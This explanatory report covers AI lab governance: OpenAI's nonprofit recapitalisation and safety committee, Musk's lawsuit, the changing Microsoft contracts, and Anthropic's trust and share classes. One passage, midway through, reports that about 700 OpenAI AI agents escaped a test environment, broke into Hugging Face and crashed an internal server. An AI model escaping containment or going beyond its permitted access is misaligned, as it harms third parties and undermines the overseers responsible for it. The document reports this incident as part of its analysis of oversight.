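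In May 2025 OpenAI dropped its plan to end the nonprofit's control. It completed a different recapitalisation on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general agreed not to oppose it. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation and received 26% of the new public benefit corporation, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft, which had invested more than $13 billion since 2019, got about 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. Microsoft also renegotiated its contracts with OpenAI, and Fortune reported that the new agreement lifted a key restriction on OpenAI's ability to raise capital.

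The table draws on a comparison of the three structures in the *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that had urged the attorneys general to block the conversion.

| | 2019 structure | December 2024 plan | October 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit's control | Controls the company's management | Has only a minority shareholder's powers | Appoints the PBC's directors and can block decisions on safety |
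| Mission and profit | Mission comes first | Directors balance the two, at best | Only the mission counts on safety and security; no such priority elsewhere |
| Nonprofit's economic rights | Reportedly about 2%, plus all profits above the caps | Reportedly about $30 billion in shares | 26%, plus a warrant for more shares |
| Control of AGI | Reserved for the nonprofit | No special right | No special right beyond the powers above |

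The campaigners thought the result was much better than the December plan but much weaker than the 2019 structure. The attorneys general deserve most of the credit for the improvement. Jennings said OpenAI dropped the original plan after "engagement and prompting" from her and California's Rob Bonta, and Taylor acknowledged that OpenAI had made several changes because of the talks. This is unusually direct evidence that a lab's legal form affected its structure. If OpenAI had started as an ordinary company, neither official would have had charitable assets to protect.

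### What the Foundation gave up and what it gained

Removing the profit caps gave investors a claim on unlimited returns. Whether the Foundation gained from the exchange depends on how valuable OpenAI becomes. OpenAI has never published its caps in full, but if they would hypothetically have taken effect after $1 trillion in total payouts, the nonprofit would have received 2% of the first $1 trillion and 100% of anything beyond that, whereas it now receives 26% of all payouts.

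If OpenAI pays out $500 billion, the nonprofit gets $10 billion under the old terms and $130 billion under the new ones. The two terms give it the same amount if the total payout is about $1.3 trillion. If OpenAI pays out $5 trillion, the nonprofit gets $1.3 trillion from its new stake, compared with just over $4 trillion under the old terms. The Foundation therefore gets much more from an ordinary success and much less from an extraordinary one, which is the case the cap was designed for.

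The warrant makes up some of the difference by entitling the Foundation to additional shares if the PBC's share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. OpenAI has not disclosed how many shares. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed when caution would be better for the public. The committee that decides whether to halt a model is part of the Foundation, which would be much richer if the share price rose tenfold.

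### The Foundation's powers on paper

The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares, Class N. Under the agreement that the California Attorney General (2025) signed with OpenAI, the holder of these shares has the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and can also remove them. The PBC needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell the company or create most kinds of new shares that vote on directors. Only the Foundation's own board can decide to give up its Class N shares.

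Shareholders, like the Foundation, can remove directors. They need a two-thirds vote, and Not For Private Gain notes that they cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share has one vote and the Foundation votes its 26% against a removal, about 90% of the remaining shares would have to support it. Microsoft could then block the removal by abstaining. The threshold becomes easier to reach as OpenAI issues new shares and the Foundation's percentage falls. The Foundation would still choose the replacement, so shareholders could use this power to punish a director but not to install their own.

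Directors of a PBC must usually balance shareholders' financial interests against other interests. On safety and security issues, however, OpenAI's charter requires its directors to consider only the mission. This rule does not cover other decisions in which profit and the mission might conflict, such as lobbying.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee enforces this rule. It can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, must not sit on the PBC's board but may attend its meetings and see the information its directors receive. The PBC must also give the Foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides.

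The state agreements gave outsiders some ways to check on this. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, whereas Delaware law lets an ordinary PBC share such a report only with its shareholders. Senior PBC staff must be available to meet Bonta's office every quarter. The Foundation must give 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control or a weakening of its own rights, and Bonta can hire experts to review the change at its expense. OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent. Members of the public cannot enforce it, so they depend on whoever is attorney general to do so.

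### Two boards with nearly the same members

The Foundation's directors are supposed to oversee the PBC's directors, but they are mostly the same people. When OpenAI finished the recapitalisation, Kolter was the only Foundation director who did not also sit on the PBC's board. On most matters other than safety, the others have to balance the mission with shareholders' interests when they meet as the PBC's board, but serve only the mission when they meet as the Foundation's board. The agreement requires them to take annual training on the difference.

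Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the final agreement protects the mission better than earlier proposals did. But she said that with so many shared directors, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reports that OpenAI did not answer the publication's questions about how it would keep the Foundation independent.

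In a later report, Not For Private Gain (2026) found no sign that the Foundation had hired anyone to help oversee the company, even though the safety committee consists of part-time directors. It also complained that the two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, sit on both boards and run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Finally, it cited Taylor's trial testimony. When a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff working on AI safety research, he called it a "grantmaking organization" and said the PBC "ensures safety". He may only have meant that the PBC does the technical work, but under the agreements the Foundation is supposed to check that work.

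OpenAI can point to Kolter's testimony in May 2026 that the committee had formally asked for a model to be delayed on two occasions, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had pushed back. This is better evidence than a charter provision because it shows the committee using its power. But it is one insider's account, and his published testimony does not make clear how long the delays lasted or how much they cost. A short delay with little money at stake would tell us little about what would happen in a dispute over billions of dollars.

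The other reply is that Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026. He attends the PBC's board meetings as a nonvoting observer. The agreement with California required, by late October, a second director who served only on the Foundation's board, so OpenAI met that deadline. It did not go far beyond the requirement, since most of the Foundation's directors still serve on both boards.

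In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Around 700 agents took part. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI staff had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later.

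The committee's best-known power, to halt a release, could not prevent the damage because the agents caused it during testing. The committee also has authority over how OpenAI develops models, so it could in principle have demanded a safer test, but only if someone had told it about the problem. OpenAI had not disclosed whether anyone did. It later said the committee would oversee the investigation. The incident suggests that part-time directors need their own staff to learn about problems before they become public. It does not prove that the directors ignored the mission, and Anthropic and Meta, which have different owners, had similar though apparently less serious incidents.

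### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who had given OpenAI about $38 million, sued Altman, Brockman and the company in 2024, alleging that they had "stolen a charity". He asked the court to unwind the restructuring, make the defendants return more than $130 billion to the nonprofit, and remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Gold and Delouya, in *Musk loses case against OpenAI*. His November 2024 complaint contained 26 claims, but he dropped the fraud claims just before the trial, and only two claims went ahead (Fortune, 2026). One was that OpenAI had breached a charitable trust by using donations for purposes the donor had not agreed to. The other was unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept money they had no right to. Musk also accused Microsoft of helping them breach the trust.

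On 18 May 2026, a nine-person jury in Oakland, California, unanimously found that Elon Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it. The time limit was three years for the charitable-trust claim and two for unjust enrichment, according to The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'*. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* gives the cut-off dates as August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he understood the full extent of OpenAI's change only in 2023. But OpenAI had sent him the announcement of its capped-profit company before publishing it in 2019, and by OpenAI's account he asked only for a clear statement that he had no financial interest in the company.

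The verdict form told jurors to stop if they found that Musk had sued too late, so they never considered whether OpenAI had broken its promises, as The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) explains. Both sides had evidence on that question. Brockman wrote in his 2017 notes that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him [Musk]" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". OpenAI says Brockman was worried about accepting Musk's terms for staying a nonprofit and then converting anyway, and that he and Sutskever never accepted those terms. CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports that two law professors testified that they saw no problem with the for-profit company. One of them, John Coates of Harvard, said it had generated about $200 billion in value for the nonprofit.

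Coates's argument is strong on money, because no donor was likely to give the nonprofit $200 billion, but it does not settle whether the founders could give up some of the nonprofit's control in exchange. A charity can become richer and still lose the power to carry out its purpose. No court has decided how much control OpenAI's nonprofit can give up before that happens. The attorneys general decided only not to object to this deal, based on the information OpenAI gave them.

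Musk said he would appeal, but a party must normally wait until the court has decided the whole case, and the antitrust claims were still open. He asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the charity claims so that he could appeal those at once. By October 2026 she had not granted one and he had not filed a notice of appeal, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, a Chinese-language legal commentary. The judge had appointed a mediator in July for all claims without a final judgment (MLex, 2026), so the two sides could still settle the charity claims before any appeal.

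### Staying private

The verdict removed a serious obstacle to an initial public offering (IPO). Investors valued the company at $852 billion at the time, and many expected it to list before the end of the year. Altman decided against it, saying at OpenAI's 2026 developer conference that the company would not go public until it could make confident claims about the safety of its models. According to Mint, he argued that listing while its models were becoming more capable could push OpenAI to put investors' expectations ahead of safety.

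Mint reported that OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. A company that can raise that much privately gives up less by delaying an IPO, so OpenAI's decision to wait is weak evidence of how much Altman would sacrifice for safety. Private investors also want returns, and in 2023 they helped force the board to take Altman back.

Shareholders currently need a stake of about $28 billion to sue over how OpenAI's directors balance competing interests. An IPO would lower that to $2 million, the threshold for listed public benefit corporations. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the safety committee's contractual powers would survive an IPO.

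Altman's reason for waiting is hard to reconcile with confidence in the 2025 structure. OpenAI's charter already forbids directors to consider shareholders' interests when they decide whether a model is safe. If that rule were enough, a falling share price should not affect the decision, but Altman evidently thinks it might.

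## Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI

Microsoft became OpenAI's biggest outside investor without owning a majority of it or having the power to choose its directors. It invested $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023 (Quartz, 2026), and each investment came with a technology contract. At Musk's trial in May 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property (IP), not control over the company (Redmond Magazine, 2026). Microsoft did not have voting control, but OpenAI needed its permission for some decisions that a company normally makes itself, including whether to build its own data centres.

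### The terms at three dates

The table draws on announcements by OpenAI (2019), Microsoft (2023), OpenAI (2025) and OpenAI (2026) and, where the companies kept terms private, on press reports. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business. An API is the interface through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models.

| Term | 2019–2023 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud exclusivity | Azure runs all of OpenAI's research, products and API | Azure alone runs the API; other products can use any cloud | Any cloud, but products launch first on Azure |
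| First refusal on new compute | Unnecessary while Azure was exclusive; added in January 2025 | Dropped; OpenAI promises to buy another $250 billion of Azure services | None; the $250 billion promise remains |
| Licence to models | Exclusive, but only for technology from before AGI | Exclusive until AGI; rights last to 2032 even after AGI | Non-exclusive, to 2032 |
| Access to research | Included | Until 2030 or AGI, whichever comes first | OpenAI winds down most transfers |
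| Revenue share | Reportedly 20% in each direction | OpenAI pays until AGI | OpenAI pays until 2030, up to a cap; Microsoft pays nothing |
| AGI clause | OpenAI's board decides when AGI has arrived | An independent panel must confirm it | None |

"Exclusive" here meant that no third company could sell the technology. OpenAI kept the right to sell it too.

The October 2025 agreement also let OpenAI develop some products with other companies, sell API access to US national security agencies on any cloud, and release some open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Companies rarely negotiate for permission they already have, so the earlier contracts probably restricted what OpenAI could publish as well as where it could sell.

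Microsoft had some say in OpenAI's management. It had a right to take part in "major decisions" that affected how it sold the technology, according to Piedmont Exedra (2026), a California news site. It also had informal influence. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Nadella objected to two possible new directors because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, GeekWire reported from the trial. He said Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and the board could have ignored it.

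### How exclusivity limited OpenAI's computing

OpenAI said in 2019 that building a product was the most obvious way to pay for computing, but that it would change the lab's focus. It chose to license some of its technology to Microsoft instead. Microsoft provided cash, discounted computing and custom-built supercomputers, and became OpenAI's only cloud provider. By 2023 the arrangement covered all of the lab's work, including the training of every model, according to OpenAI (2023).

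Exclusivity meant OpenAI could have only as much computing as Microsoft was willing and able to build. If OpenAI wanted ten data centres and Microsoft thought only six would pay for themselves, OpenAI would get six. Under a right of first refusal, OpenAI would have to offer all ten to Microsoft but could take the four it turned down to another supplier. Without either restriction, OpenAI could give all ten to whoever made the best offer. A right of first refusal still favours Microsoft, because a rival may not want to spend months planning a data centre that Microsoft can decide to build itself.

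In January 2025, after Altman had complained several times about a lack of computing capacity, the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusivity on new capacity with a right of first refusal, according to Heise's *OpenAI may now also use cloud providers other than Microsoft*. Microsoft also approved OpenAI's plan to build extra capacity, mainly for research and training (Microsoft, 2025). GeekWire reported at the time that the change cleared the way for Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project with Oracle and others. OpenAI later signed deals for computing or chips with Google, Nvidia and Amazon.

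Exclusivity probably only partly caused OpenAI's computing shortage, since AI chips were scarce everywhere in 2023. The arrangement also held back Microsoft's own research. Nadella testified that the company could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing from its own AI teams. Google DeepMind researchers have similarly lost chips to outside customers.

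OpenAI can now buy from anyone, but it has promised much of its future spending to Microsoft. Business Standard's *OpenAI ends Microsoft exclusivity; frees path for Amazon, Google deals* reports that OpenAI must use the $250 billion of Azure services by 2032. That averages about $35 billion a year, close to the $36 billion in revenue that OpenAI expected for 2026, according to SmartAsset's *OpenAI IPO Date*.

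OpenAI's commitment to buy from Microsoft makes Microsoft dependent on OpenAI too. In early 2026, OpenAI accounted for about 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of commercial contracts, according to Storyboard18's *Microsoft’s OpenAI bet drives $7.6 billion profit jump*. OpenAI loses money and can pay for these orders, worth roughly $280 billion, only if other investors keep funding it. Microsoft therefore had a reason not to enforce its rights so strictly that OpenAI struggled to grow.

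### The licence and the AGI clause

The licence gave Microsoft the results of OpenAI's research. Microsoft could put OpenAI's models into products such as Copilot, its AI assistant, and it also received what Nadella called "know-how". Although Microsoft also competes with OpenAI, it could place 20 full-time employees inside the lab, and it will eventually be entitled to place one for every ten OpenAI employees. If OpenAI had 5,000 staff, Microsoft could place 500 people there.

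Nadella wanted this access because Microsoft was, in his words, "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". In an April 2022 email shown at the trial, he wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had relied on Microsoft for the software in its early personal computers, and Microsoft went on to dominate the industry.

The AGI clause threatened to end this access. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* explains that only OpenAI's board could declare that the company had achieved AGI. After that declaration, Microsoft could keep using existing models but risked losing access to all later ones. AI models go out of date quickly, so within a year or two Microsoft might have been selling a much weaker product than its rivals.

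The contract defined AGI as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work", which is open to interpretation. It reportedly also included a financial test. Simon Willison, a software developer who traced the clause's history, quotes a press report that the threshold was the total profit owed to OpenAI's early investors, about $100 billion. Because this test was based on profit, a hugely popular shopping assistant might have passed it and a system that cured diseases but sold at a low price might have failed.

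The AGI clause served OpenAI's mission by keeping the most powerful technology from a commercial partner. But it also gave OpenAI a financial reason to declare AGI early, since doing so would have let it stop sharing revenue with Microsoft. Outsiders would have had trouble telling whether any decision by the directors was a scientific judgment or a negotiating tactic.

Microsoft also had leverage, because OpenAI needed its consent to restructure. In 2025 Microsoft was withholding that consent to get the clause removed, according to a report by The Information summarised in The Decoder's *Microsoft is reportedly barred from building its own AGI until 2030*. The October agreement was a compromise. Microsoft supported the recapitalisation, and its rights to OpenAI's models would now last until 2032, even if AGI came first. An independent panel would have to verify any declaration of AGI, but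 a verified declaration would still end Microsoft's exclusivity, its access to research and its share of revenue.

### What a 20% revenue share costs

OpenAI reportedly pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, though neither company has publicly confirmed the rate, as Infobae's *Microsoft recibió USD 10.000 millones de OpenAI en un trimestre* (2026) notes. At that rate, OpenAI would owe Microsoft $6 billion on $30 billion of annual revenue, even if it made no profit. If its other costs were $45 billion, the payment would increase its loss from $15 billion to $21 billion. A shareholder with a quarter of the company but no revenue share would have no profits to claim that year.

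The payment also takes a large part of the money OpenAI has left for research. If OpenAI spends 60 cents of each dollar of sales on computing to serve customers, it has 40 cents left for everything else, and Microsoft takes half of that.

Until April 2026, Microsoft also paid OpenAI 20% of what it earned selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. Microsoft received $865.8 million from OpenAI, net of its own payments, in the first nine months of 2025, according to leaked documents cited in Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*.

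The April 2026 agreement ended Microsoft's revenue-share payments to OpenAI and capped OpenAI's payments to Microsoft. The Information reported that the cap is $38 billion in total, but The Standard notes that Reuters could not verify this. At a rate of 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion of sales. If it sold only $30 billion a year, it would pay about $28 billion by the end of 2030 and never reach the cap. The cap therefore benefits OpenAI only if its sales grow quickly, which it evidently expects. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* gives an estimated saving of $97 billion through 2030, which implies about $675 billion of sales.

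Microsoft now seems to earn much more from OpenAI's use of Azure than from its share of OpenAI's revenue. It received $10 billion from its commercial agreements with OpenAI in the quarter to September 2026, almost 11% of Microsoft's total revenue. Microsoft did not break this figure down, but SmartAsset cites reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue had passed $40 billion, or about $10 billion a quarter. A 20% share of that would be about $2 billion.

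### Amazon and the April 2026 terms

In February 2026 OpenAI reached a $50 billion deal with Amazon, whose cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), is Azure's main rival. Amazon also invested in the funding round that OpenAI completed in March, according to Verdict's *Microsoft, OpenAI revise partnership to end exclusive AI model rights*. OpenAI wanted to sell its products, including Frontier, which is for AI agents, through AWS.

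In a joint statement on the day of the announcement, Microsoft and OpenAI said the Amazon deal did not change their own agreement. Azure would still host Frontier and remain the only cloud for "stateless" APIs, which keep no memory of earlier requests. Any stateless request arising from the work with Amazon would have to go to Azure.

The line between stateless and stateful services is difficult to draw for AI agents. An agent that spends a week checking a company's accounts needs a record of what it has already done, so the service as a whole is not stateless. But each step might involve a separate, stateless request to the underlying model. Amazon could run the system that keeps the record and still depend on Azure to run the model.

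The Financial Times reported that by March Microsoft was considering legal action against both companies. Nadella and Altman then reportedly negotiated new terms themselves. Under the agreement they announced on 27 April, OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, as long as it offers them on Azure first. Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, but OpenAI can no longer end it or stop sharing revenue by declaring AGI. "We gave up exclusivity in return for certainty," a person familiar with Microsoft's position said, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal*.

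OpenAI also told the newspaper that it would wind down transfers of frontier research, except for what Microsoft needs to sell its models. The October 2025 agreement defined research as the confidential methods used to develop models, and included models that OpenAI built only for internal use. It treated weights, the numbers a model learns in training, separately and let Microsoft keep its rights to them. If OpenAI still uses that definition, Microsoft can run and adapt the models OpenAI sells, but will no longer learn how to train their successors or see OpenAI's internal models.

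### Microsoft's own models

The contracts restricted Microsoft's research as well as OpenAI's. Until October 2025, they barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the computing it could use to train a model, according to Goldman and Kahn (2025). Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pursue Superintelligence After OpenAI Deal* (2025) also reports that Microsoft had agreed not to pursue AGI, and OpenAI's announcement lists Microsoft's freedom to do so among the changes. A limit on computing still applies if Microsoft uses OpenAI's technology to pursue AGI, but it is far above what training the leading models of 2025 required.

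Nine days after that announcement, Microsoft said it was forming a "superintelligence" team under Mustafa Suleyman, whom it had hired from the start-up Inflection in 2024. By June 2026, Microsoft had a reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1. *Microsoft Built Its Own AI To Depend On OpenAI And Anthropic Less* (Tech Times, 2026) reported Microsoft's claim that testers in a blind comparison preferred the model to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In July, *Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that the company was using its own models for some features that had relied on OpenAI and Anthropic.

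In November 2026 Microsoft announced MAI Code 2, a coding model that it says delivers 98% of the performance of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at 40% of the price. The Indian Express' *Microsoft takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with cheaper AI models, flexible licensing* points out that Microsoft selected the benchmarks and that discounts may explain part of the price difference. Microsoft's general-purpose frontier model is still in development. According to The Korea Times' *Microsoft unveils AI models for coding, cybersecurity as it takes on Anthropic* (2026), Suleyman told Reuters that his top priority was alignment, or making sure that AI behaves as intended, and that OpenAI's Hugging Face incident had made him focus more on safeguards.

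The timing suggests that the contract had been holding Microsoft back. Microsoft had also been giving OpenAI much of the computing power that a rival lab of its own would have needed, so it might have depended on OpenAI for its best models even if it had been free to compete.

Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology may also have helped it catch up. In October 2026 Suleyman told employees that Microsoft's base model (a model not yet trained for particular tasks) was better than the one behind OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and had needed only a quarter of the computing. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 using less compute* reports that Microsoft compared the two "privately and confidentially", using technical information about OpenAI's models. Few companies can test their work against a competitor's confidential models. On its earnings call for the first quarter of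 2026, Microsoft also said it was building on OpenAI's IP to make its own products cheaper to run.

### What OpenAI gained and what it gave up

Nadella told the court that Microsoft had backed OpenAI when nobody else would, and that it could have lost everything. That may be too generous to Microsoft, because Brockman had found plenty of interested investors in 2018. But most could offer only money, whereas Microsoft could also build supercomputers. Few other companies could do so on that scale, and one of them was Google, OpenAI's main rival at the time.

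According to California Insider, a January 2023 memo to Microsoft's board gave a target return of $92 billion on its $13 billion investment, or about seven times its money. The memo included the 20% annual increase in the limit on Microsoft's returns that the press had reported. That limit was still much stricter than the first-round investors' 100 times, but the recapitalisation removed it. At OpenAI's March 2026 valuation of $852 billion, the 25% stake that Microsoft held in June was worth about $213 billion, or 16 times what it had invested. Its stake had fallen to 24% by September.

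OpenAI's main complaint was about lost customers. Its revenue chief, Denise Dresser, wrote in a memo shortly before the April agreement that the partnership had been "foundational to our success" but had "limited our ability to meet enterprises where they are". She called demand since the Amazon deal "frankly staggering", Windows Central's *The work we're doing together remains ambitious* reports. A sales executive has reason to blame a contract for missed sales, but Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, agreed that the exclusive deal had made it harder for AWS and Google Cloud customers to use OpenAI's products. He expected more of them to consider OpenAI alongside Anthropic.

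Microsoft's effect on OpenAI's research is harder to establish, because the cost of training models would probably have pushed the lab towards products regardless of who invested in it. The published terms and Nadella's testimony show that Microsoft restricted where OpenAI could run and sell its models, but not that it chose what OpenAI's researchers studied.

Microsoft's power over OpenAI weakened as the lab found other partners. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) reports that OpenAI already had deals with AWS and Google Cloud before the April agreement gave it full permission to sell through them. In March, OpenAI had raised $122 billion from investors including SoftBank, Amazon, Nvidia and Microsoft. With that much money from other backers, it could risk a legal fight with Microsoft. Such a fight would have been far more dangerous in 2019, when Microsoft was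 OpenAI's only source of computing.

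## Anthropic's trust, founder vote and stock market listing

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI in 2020 and started their own company the next year. Dario Amodei became its chief executive and his sister Daniela its president. They set it up as a public benefit corporation (PBC), so it could sell shares to investors from the start. OpenAI adopted the same legal form ten years after it was founded.

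Starting as a PBC also meant Anthropic had fewer outside supervisors. It was never a charity, so no attorney general had charitable assets to protect when it later changed who controlled it. Its first charter, quoted by Willison (2026), committed it to developing AI for the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". By 2023 the aim was the long-term benefit of humanity. Under either wording, the directors decide what counts as a benefit.

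### How the trust came to choose most of the board

The founders did not think PBC status was enough. Anthropic explained in 2023 that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, whereas AI could do great harm to people who own no shares and have no contract with the company. It therefore created a shareholder with no financial interest, the Long-Term Benefit Trust. This purpose trust has five trustee seats and holds a special class of shares, Class T, that let it elect directors. Anthropic expected the trust to stay out of ordinary business and focus on extreme events, for instance by making sure that managers had incentives to test models for catastrophic risks and not just to release them before competitors do.

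Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. They were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of Evidence Action, Neil "Buddy" Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures and Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher who now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

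The trust gained its board seats in stages. Under the charter described in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* (2024), the last stage would begin on 24 May 2027 or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion, whichever came first. By November 2024 Anthropic had reportedly raised $13.7 billion. But it did not announce that trust-appointed directors were a majority until 14 April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board.

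That majority lasted about five weeks. Jay Kreps, whom the trust had appointed, resigned on 22 May, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics. In October the seat was still empty, and *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) lists three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders. For at least four months, then, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie on a board that the trust was supposed to control. The trustees could have ended this at any time by filling the seat.

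Outsiders found even basic facts hard to establish. Anthropic had not said who appointed Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, so loops, one such outsider, had to infer by elimination that the trust had appointed him.

Shah, who chairs the trust, is the only original trustee left. The other trustees are Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist who joined in October 2026. One seat is vacant. Before Stubbs joined, Kingston observed that the trustees knew a lot about foreign policy and economic disruption but less about the danger of losing control of AI. Matheny and Christiano, who knew that subject best, had left by spring 2024.

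### Five classes of shares

Anthropic reorganised its shares for its IPO in November 2026. The table draws on descriptions of its prospectus in Lichtenberg's (2026) *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* and Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

| Class | Main holders | Economic rights | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | Yes | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote |
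| F | Founder LLC, a company made up of the seven founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of seven directors, with a restriction on one of them |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners; Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund | Yes | None, unless the law requires a vote |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Certain limited matters |

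The general vote covers shareholder proposals and the election of the three directors the trust does not choose. Classes F and T both resemble the "golden share" described at the start.

A Class N share normally becomes a Class A share when its owner sells it to an unrelated buyer. If Google sold its stake, voluntarily or because a regulator required it, the buyers would gain votes that Google never had, but not enough to outvote the founders.

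### The founders' vote

The founders' special share was a late addition. In August 2026 *The Information* reported that Anthropic was preparing to give its leaders extra voting power for the first time, to protect them from shareholder pressure (*Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*). By September Anthropic was asking shareholders to approve the change.

After the IPO, each of the seven founders has about 3.2% of the Class A shares, or about 22% together. All the Class A shares combined carry only 49.9% of the general vote, so each founder's own shares carry 1.6% of it, Financial Express reports. If all seven agree, they have about 61% of the vote, with 50.1% from the Class F share and 11% from their own shares.

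If Anthropic doubles the number of Class A shares to raise money and the founders buy none of the new ones, their stake in Class A falls from 22% to 11%, which carries less than 6% of the general vote. The Class F share still carries 50.1%, because Anthropic recalculates its weight at every vote. In an ordinary company, the founders' share of the votes would fall from 22% to 11%.

The founders' economic stake is much smaller than their voting power. They own about 1.67 billion shares, or roughly 10% of the company, based on the 847 million shares held by Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, which are about 5%. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, and Lichtenberg notes that a founder could give away 98% and still have a say in the Class F vote. If all seven did that, they would own less than half a percent of Class A and keep their majority.

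Each founder has one vote inside Founder LLC, so four of the seven can usually direct the share, though some decisions need a larger majority. Dario Amodei cannot control it alone, whereas Mark Zuckerberg can control Meta. Four of the founders lead technical work: Tom Brown (computing), Jared Kaplan (science), Sam McCandlish (architecture) and Chris Olah (interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models). Benjamin Mann, often called a co-founder, has no vote, according to Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*.

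If the founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F vote is split in the same proportion as the other shareholders' votes, which gives public shareholders power they otherwise lack. Suppose one founder has left, the remaining six split three to three over a proposal for an outside safety audit, and Class A holders back it by 70% to 30%. The Class F vote then also splits 70–30, and the proposal passes.

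A founder can lose membership by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for misconduct. If fewer than three members remain for 90 days in a row, a 450-day transition begins, after which Anthropic takes back the Class F share without paying for it, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*. Class A holders would then elect the directors not chosen by the trust, whose own share has no expiry date. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* adds that directors would also begin serving staggered three-year terms, which would slow any attempt to take over the board.

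### Who can overrule the trust

The "failsafe" provisions in Anthropic's 2023 announcement allowed a large enough supermajority of shareholders to change the trust without the trustees' consent. The size required would grow as the trust gained power. Because Anthropic did not publish the thresholds, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* criticized the company for never having shown that the trust could do anything its shareholders disliked.

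The charter, which Zach Stein-Perlman later obtained from the State of Delaware, was partly reassuring. At least 75% of the board had to approve any change to the trust's rights in it, so three trust-appointed directors on a board of five could have blocked a change. In the version in force in October 2026, loops found nothing that let other shareholders override the trust. Any such mechanism would have had to be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

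The one thing Anthropic has disclosed about that agreement is that the company itself, and groups of shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough, can go to court to enforce it. So the people who can enforce the agreement include those the trust is meant to restrain. Stein-Perlman first saw this as a possible loophole. An independent person then told him that it was normal in Delaware and mattered only if the trustees broke the rules, but Stein-Perlman had not verified this.

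The IPO introduced a more specific limit on the trust, which freely chooses only three of its four directors. It needs the approval of the board's nominating committee to appoint the fourth, or to remove that director without alleging misconduct. If the committee refuses, Anthropic's employees vote, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee, and Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the founders are likely to control it.

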